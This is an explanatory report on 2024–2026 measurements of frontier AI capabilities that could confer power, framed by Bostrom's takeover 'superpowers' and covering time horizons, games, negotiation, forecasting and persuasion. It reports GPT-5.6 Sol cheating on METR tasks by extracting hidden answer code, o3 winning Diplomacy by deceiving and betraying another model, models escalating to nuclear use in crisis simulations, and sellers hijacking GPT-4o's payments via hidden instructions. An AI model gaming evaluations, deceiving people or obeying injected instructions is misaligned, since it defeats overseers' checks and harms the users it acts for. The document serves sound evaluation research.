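# Where frontier AI stood in 2024–2026 on the capabilities that could give it power

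## The six capabilities and how they are measured

Power-relevant capabilities are skills that an AI system could use to gain money, influence, access or control over events. Writers on AI risk usually name six: strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking, research, economic usefulness and the ability to improve AI itself. Arguments about whether advanced AI could gain decisive power over human affairs depend largely on these skills. For years, the people making these arguments had little to rely on besides thought experiments. Between 2024 and December 2026, companies, government institutes and academic groups tested frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) in all six areas, often alongside human experts, and began to record what the models did outside tests.

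The six capabilities come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. One could lead to the others, since an AI good at AI research might build itself social skills it lacked. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argues that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, yet most of the brain's growth before modern humans appeared brought no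 such gain.

Nobody tests for Bostrom's superpowers directly. Researchers measure smaller things that stand in for them.

| Capability | Bostrom's heading, and its use to an AI seeking control | Present-day stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification: raising its own intelligence | Length of software task a model can finish; how far AI speeds up research inside AI companies |
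| Strategic reasoning | Strategizing: reaching distant goals against opposition | Games, negotiation, forecasting |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation: winning support, escaping human control | Experiments on what people believe or do after talking with a model |
| Hacking | Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Security tasks, simulated networks, records of real attacks |
| Research | Technology research: military force, surveillance, space transport | Mathematical proofs, laboratory results |
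| Economic usefulness | Economic productivity: earning money to spend on a takeover | Professional assignments, workplace studies, attempts by AI to make money |

Some of these measures match their capabilities only loosely. Forecasting tournaments and board games test only part of strategizing, because neither has an opponent who can change the rules partway through. The closest thing to a direct measurement of intelligence amplification is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI speeds up a lab's human researchers, which is quite different from an AI rewriting itself. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

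### Four comparators

Whether a model is "superhuman" depends on which humans it is compared with. An evaluator can compare it with a typical professional, an elite specialist, the best team, or the best human using tools, roughly in rising order of difficulty. A superhuman system is better than the best specialists or teams at the same task, not just better than a typical professional. The tools in the last comparison now include AI. To beat an expert who can use the same model, the model must do better alone than with the expert's help.

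Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* when they gave AI agents a small set of unresolved software issues from METR's own code. Agents are models that run in a loop with tools and take many steps towards a goal by themselves. The researchers also timed two groups of people on the same work. Contractors, who were skilled but new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times.

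Suppose an agent solves half of the issues that take a contractor two hours. The maintainers would take between 7 and 24 minutes on the same issues. It would be accurate to say either that the agent can do two hours of a professional's work or that it can do less than half an hour of a specialist's. Much of the maintainers' advantage presumably comes from familiarity rather than talent, but the reason wouldn't matter to an employer deciding who should do the work.

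### Tests, baselines and field evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Since every model faces the same tasks, benchmarks are an easy way to rank models, and the ranking is usually sound. But a ten-point gain may reflect a small improvement in ability or an enormous one, depending on which problems are in the set. Benchmarks also stop separating models once scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves later models almost no room to do better. Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index has no natural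 unit, however, so it is hard to tell how large a difference in ability two points represent.

To compare a model with people, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, reported with their level of skill. The quality of a baseline depends on who was recruited, what they were paid and how much time they had. The choice of tasks can also bias the comparison. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of some well-known benchmarks kept only problems that the best models of the day got wrong, which makes people look better relative to models.

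An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. An extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive grid puzzles. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard scaffold and 99.9% for the same model with an adapter for the provider. Effects are usually smaller. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, only two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse. Still, a low score shows that a model failed with a particular scaffold, and the model may do better with a better one. A high score is firmer evidence of what a model can do, provided it did not cheat.

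Other methods involve people or workplaces. Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it, or with a newer AI than with an older one. It captures the value of a model that often fails alone but saves a skilled user hours. However, it cannot show what the model could do unaided, and the result depends on who the users are. Researchers can measure uplift in controlled trials or estimate it from records of use. METR's *February 2026 progress report*, for example, mentions an exploratory attempt to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents. Transcripts are quick to gather, but someone has to guess how long the job would have taken without the agent.

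In an expert-task test, judges compare AI output on a professional assignment, such as a legal brief or a financial model, with an expert's. Judges can penalise faults that an automatic check would miss. METR found that its agents performed substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Expert-task tests don't cover the rest of the job, such as finding out what the client wants or noticing that the question is the wrong one, because the assignment arrives complete.

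A field study measures AI's effect in real workplaces, markets or populations. It comes closest of these methods to measuring real-world leverage, the change a capability can bring about against real obstacles and opponents. Field studies are slow, so their findings often concern models that companies have already replaced, and researchers rarely control who uses the AI. Field results can also differ greatly from test results. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based estimates of the task length models can handle at 80% success are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work, though the benchmark figure is itself extrapolated from Epoch AI's index.

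### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a stated probability of success. It is an attempt to measure AI ability in a unit that anyone can understand.

METR assembled a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks (170 in the original version), then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. One of the shortest is a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial trading simulator run much faster on graphics chips. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues used more than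 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

METR then runs the agent several times on every task and scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs.

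The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to success against the logarithm of human time. The formula that Kwa and colleagues use comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time human experts need, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is a slope that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve stands at 0.8.

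For example, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures the forum user tdko recorded at the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the slope is 1.386 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. For an eight-hour task (t = 480 minutes), (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.8), or 26 to 27% depending on rounding.

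That figure is less certain than it looks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes, although the model itself had not changed. With the same slope, GPT-5's estimated chance of completing an eight-hour task becomes about 34% at the central estimate and 50% at the top of the interval.

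The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, but people most often mistake it for the time an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model can also finish some tasks longer than its horizon. In the 2025 paper, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as the longest task a model can finish, although it then gives the correct procedure. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A model with a 50% success rate can still be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never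 solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different models on one scale. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours, which in a sense makes GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times harder. But equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Their method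 predicted held-out data better than the standard fit did, so the correction deserves some weight. It mostly affects older models, whose horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes.

It is also unclear why success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. On that theory, GPT-5 would have about a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of the 25 that METR measured. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the fitted curve cannot show whether this is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, would produce the same apparent decline. A horizon is therefore a fair summary of results across many tasks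 but a poor guide to how the risk of failure changes during a single task.

The method is least reliable on the long tasks that frontier models can now do. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on the new suite is about a working week. The UK AI Security Institute also uses time horizons to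 measure hacking ability.

Published measurements lag behind the models because each horizon evaluation takes METR at least a week or two. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

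## Strategic reasoning: games, negotiation and forecasting

Strategic reasoning is the ability to choose actions that lead towards a distant goal while others respond to them. A union leader deciding when to call a strike needs it, because the employer may stockpile goods or wait, and a plan that ignores those responses can fail.

Strategic reasoning is easily confused with calculation, persistence and forecasting. In chess, the rules fix every legal move and both players see the whole board, so a program that calculates far enough ahead has little need to guess what its opponent is thinking. Working through a long to-do list takes memory and persistence, but usually involves no opponent. Forecasting informs strategy, but a negotiator who knows that the other side has a 70% chance of rejecting an offer still has to decide whether to make it, and can change the odds by making a different one.

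Specialised engines have beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker for years, but they didn't do so until 2026 at Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, an engine from four American universities, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Ataraxos had played 163 million games against itself, and it uses a second neural network to estimate the identities of hidden pieces. However, it can only play Stratego. An AI seeking power would need to handle disputes that nobody had trained it for, so how well general language models play matters more.

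### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Most of the evidence comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models of February 2026 at chess, poker and Werewolf.

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The models received the position and the earlier moves as text, with no list of legal moves, and a model that failed to produce a legal move in four attempts lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, followed by o3 (1009) and GPT-5.2 (933). These ratings can't be compared with a human player's, because the researchers set the weakest model's rating to zero. Games tended to be even through the opening, with one model pulling ahead later. Weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on, so the ratings partly reflect how well a model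 keeps track of the board.

In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, they played every series of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Folding every hand loses at most 75, because the forced bet is one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at chess, lost 15.2.

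The margin of a poker win depends on the strength of the opponents. The specialised engine Libratus beat four top professionals in 2017 by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2's margin was three times as large, but its opponents were GPT-5 mini and eight other models.

Werewolf comes closer to strategy in the everyday sense. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate the others by night. By day, everyone argues about who the werewolves are and votes to remove a suspect. The werewolves have to lie convincingly, and the villagers have to work out who is lying. Because the result depends on a player's role and teammates, the researchers used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best both as werewolves and as villagers. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, they could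 spot players whose votes didn't match their public claims and use this to build agreement among their teammates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their own side when they played the Seer, a villager who has private information and must share it without attracting suspicion.

The arena has since grown. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report results for 39 models in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker and a bargaining game, though not Werewolf. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an overall rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points higher can expect to take this share of the points:

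expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Carbon would therefore take about 60% of the points against Fable 5.2 and about 82% against o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and is rated 165. That is a big improvement on o3, but o3 would still win or draw quite often.

The Game Arena ranking also differs from rankings of general ability. Epoch AI's combined index puts Claude Opus 5.5 above Gemini 4 Argon, by 169 to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Game Arena ranks Argon higher, and Argon would be expected to win about 68% of the points against Opus 5.5. The overall rating also doesn't reflect a single skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating when Plomecka and colleagues first compared them, but Opus 5 won their matches at every board game except chess, and Sol won at poker by 118 to 82.

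Google runs the arena and makes the two top-ranked models. The rules of each game determine the winner, which leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring, but Google chose the games. Some of them are also poor tests of strategy. Checkers and Four in a Row are solved games, meaning that a program can already play them perfectly, and a language model that did the same would mainly show that it can calculate.

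### Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises

In Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games against people. It scored more than twice the average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a planning engine trained on Diplomacy, which chose the moves, with a language model, which wrote messages to fit them.

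General models have since played Diplomacy without a planning engine. In 2025 the media company Every set a range of them against one another, and OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely through deception. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to switch sides by promising a four-way draw, then betrayed it. The only other model to win was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company ran a small number of games with no human players, so Cicero's league results are still better evidence of how AI compares with people at the game. A model that believes what it is told is also easier to beat than an experienced player who expects betrayal.

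In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

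In their written reasoning, the models considered what the opponent believed about them. They built a reputation for keeping their word and sometimes exploited it later. They also escalated readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or make a real concession, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

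Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but when it knew a crisis would end on a fixed turn, it escalated sharply towards the end and won three quarters of those games. An evaluator who had seen only one format would have badly misjudged how the model behaves.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record, winning eight of its 12 games against the other models. A fair coin would land heads at least eight times in 12 tosses about one time in five, so the games don't establish that it was the best strategist. They are even weaker evidence of how a model would do against a real state. Payne's models faced other models with similar training, in a simulation whose designer decided what each action would achieve. A real government has allies, a divided cabinet and intelligence that may be wrong, and its leaders will live with the consequences.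 No human officials played the same scenarios, so we don't know whether people would have escalated less or won more often.

### Long games and the problem of the loophole

A crisis simulation lasts a few dozen turns at most. Some video games require thousands of decisions, so they better test whether a model can stick to a goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, but its first complete run took 813 hours, compared with a few dozen for a person. A second run, with an improved scaffold, took about half as long. Finishing the game is mostly evidence of persistence, because its computer-controlled opponents don't adapt to the player and many guides to it are online.

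In the strategy game *Civilization*, players build rival empires over hundreds of turns. *Vox Deorum* (2025) describes 2,327 full games of *Civilization V* in which a language model set the overall policy and the game's ordinary software moved the units. The two models tested, both open-weight, did about as well as an improved version of the game's built-in computer player. Matching it is a fairly low bar, because strong human players routinely beat *Civilization*'s computer opponents.

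For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI picked an obscure game to try to get around memorised guides. In *Earthborne Rangers*, a lone player explores a wilderness and completes objectives using a deck of cards they build. The opening segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models played it up to 30 times, taking notes as they went, but Epoch AI found no improvement from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suffered 2.1 points of fatigue (the game's version of damage) per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried very few kinds of deck, even though most of their playthroughs were for practice and the choice of deck could double the maximum score. With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives.

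This result was out of date within months. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarises the researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the planning the benchmark was supposed to measure. Epoch AI then banned the card.

Astra won fairly. The card it used was legal, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* notes that the best human participant used it too. Earlier models had played the same card without making full use of it, and finding a route to the goal that others have missed is a large part of strategy. But one such discovery can produce any number of perfect scores, and they are little evidence of how the player would cope if the route closed, as it usually does in a contest between people because the loser notices it.

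Astra seems to have done more than win through a loophole and then fail when conditions changed, which would have shown little strategic reasoning. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the top human. The published scores for recent models all come from the game without the card. Some models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

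Still, removing a card before the game starts is a mild change, because the models planned for the new rules from the beginning and never had to give up a working plan halfway through. There is little evidence about how they handle that. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. Astra got further than any other AI system, but after an exploding monster killed it, it spent hours growing potatoes. One anecdote doesn't prove much, but it shows a model getting sidetracked after a setback, which final scores tend not to show.

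Some of these failures may come from poor memory rather than poor judgment. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, players have to discover the rules by experimenting. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on them so much preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard scaffold. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than thinking harder on each turn. Once a frontier model has understood how a puzzle works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person does, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

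### Negotiation

In most of these games one player's gain is another's loss, but negotiators can both gain by reaching a deal. In Game Arena's bargaining game, two players exchange messages and proposals about how to divide a set of items. Neither knows what the items are worth to the other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at this game than Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 had a slightly higher overall rating at the time.

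An agent's instructions also affect how well it negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. Both findings would be familiar to anyone who teaches people to negotiate. Because the competition compared prompts, it doesn't show how much a better model would improve the results.

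Anthropic addressed that question with real goods in Project Deal (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. They also sold items for $2 to $3 more and bought them for about that much less, a difference of around a tenth of the price of a typical deal. People with Haiku agents rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus agents did, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the disadvantage.

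Small advantages like this could add up over many transactions. But the participants were colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, and few had a reason to bargain hard. No professional buyers took part, and one with years of experience might do better than either model.

Larger markets have exposed weaknesses that a one-to-one negotiation would miss. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated economy in which agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a builder among agents acting for businesses. The main experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models of the time came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the right options, but did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Businesses that answered quickly benefited most, because customer agents tended to accept the first reasonable proposal.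 This gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

Some models were also easy to manipulate. Dishonest sellers redirected all of GPT-4o's payments by hiding instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks. Frontier models have improved a lot since, so these particular failures may no longer occur. The experiment still shows why bargaining skill isn't enough, because an agent that haggles well will lose money if it accepts the first offer it sees or obeys instructions from the other side. Experiments in which agents run whole businesses test some of the same weaknesses over longer periods.

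### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to score than strategy, because sooner or later the event either happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each that doesn't adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. A forecaster who said 99% for all ten would score about 0.20. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

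The strictest human standard is the superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. On that trend they would match superforecasters around November 2026, although the institute's range was December 2025 to January 2028.

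The central projected date has now passed, and today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so some of them may well have caught up. But the trend line is weak evidence that they have, because the last few hundredths of improvement in Brier score may be harder to achieve than the first.

The forecasting site Metaculus holds tournaments in which bots, usually language models with added software for searching the news, answer the same questions as people. Its professional forecasters beat the leading bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, ahead of several hundred human entrants. At that time, the best AI systems were better forecasters than most keen amateurs but worse than a team of professionals.

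For someone trying to gain power, forecasts of this kind are useful but limited. Forecasters in a tournament are given questions that have a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer. A strategist has to work out which questions to ask, and many of them concern how a rival would respond to a move the strategist hasn't made yet. Tournaments can't score forecasts about every possible move, because only one of the moves will happen.

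### The gap to the best human strategists

The clearest comparison with elite players comes from *Slay the Spire*, a single-player video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of battles. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models went within months from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85%.

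The original game is nearly a decade old, so models have trained on a lot of writing about it. On the sequel, which came out in 2026 and has an easier top setting, Astra won 35% of runs, while the best human players win about 95%. Astra's success therefore doesn't depend only on memorised advice, but it remains far behind the best players in both games. Progress has been so fast that this gap may soon narrow.

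Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers, however, are single-player games in which the opposition follows fixed rules. Comparisons with people are scarcer when opponents make their own decisions. Game Arena's leaderboard includes no human players. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues roughly estimated the models' chess strength by playing them against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels, but they had no equivalent for Werewolf. Payne's crises, Every's Diplomacy games and the bargaining experiments had no human baseline either. Earthborne Rangers does have a human baseline, but it comes from 13 people with very different amounts of experience, recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

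Strategy outside games may have no human baseline to compare models against. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or a war with a different leader to see who does better, and people who win big contests are often lucky or have more resources. Language models are well short of the best people at the hardest setting of a card game, but no test so far comes close to measuring how far they are from a great general or party leader.

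## Persuasion: changing what people believe and do

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication. A fundraiser who talks a reluctant passer-by into giving £5 has persuaded them, but not if the passer-by was already going to give it. To measure persuasion, researchers therefore need to know what people would have believed or done without the communication.

Persuasion studies usually measure attitudes, such as agreement with a policy, because a questionnaire can record them in seconds. Votes and purchases are harder to observe, and people often don't act on their opinions. Deception, or causing someone to believe something false, can persuade people, but so can honest arguments. Mobilising many people requires coordination as well as persuading each person. A strike leader, for example, needs thousands of workers to stop on the same morning, and each will hesitate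 unless they expect the others to stop too.

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI model for about ten minutes, and then rate it again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their initial ratings. If the first group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 48, the model has shifted opinion by 10 points.

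A 10-point average shift could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers instead count how many people support a policy, and a 10-point effect is then ten more supporters in every hundred people. The two kinds of result can't be compared directly.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

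To isolate the effect of model size on persuasion, the researchers gave a range of open models identical training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect, or 1.6 when commercial models were included. The commercial models alone showed no reliable relationship, probably because their developers had trained them in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 1.6-point trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

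That difference came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sending that reply, added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. This method raised a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money or computing power could therefore build a fairly persuasive model without a large company's safeguards.

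Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving models information about the person they were talking to, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Similarly, an earlier paper, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive overall than generic ones.

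The instructions given to a model made a bigger difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

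The researchers checked 466,769 of those claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with professionals', and judged 81% accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

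The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Later results suggest that the advantage of facts depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. A plausible explanation is that newer models already choose a reasonable strategy, which a fixed instruction can disrupt.

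### Persuasion about candidates

People usually hold much firmer views on presidential candidates than on policies, so elections are a harder test of persuasion. In the late summer of 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the same candidate. People who talked with the other candidate's chatbot moved towards that candidate, by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale for one candidate and about 2.3 for the other.

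The effects were larger in other votes. In experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. A chatbot discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had a double-digit effect. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so a few more facts were probably less likely to change their minds.

Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that even the US effects were larger than the average effect of political advertising, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were most persuasive when they discussed policy instead of personality and gave specific evidence. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts.

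### Against human persuaders

The first studies to compare AI with human persuaders used ordinary members of the public. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the pairs that weren't tied. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Much larger experiments later found only tiny gains from personalisation, which are hard to reconcile with this result.

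Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders a bonus for steering others towards particular answers in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded more often than they did, whether the answers were right or wrong. But the persuaders were online survey workers, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would compare with professionals.

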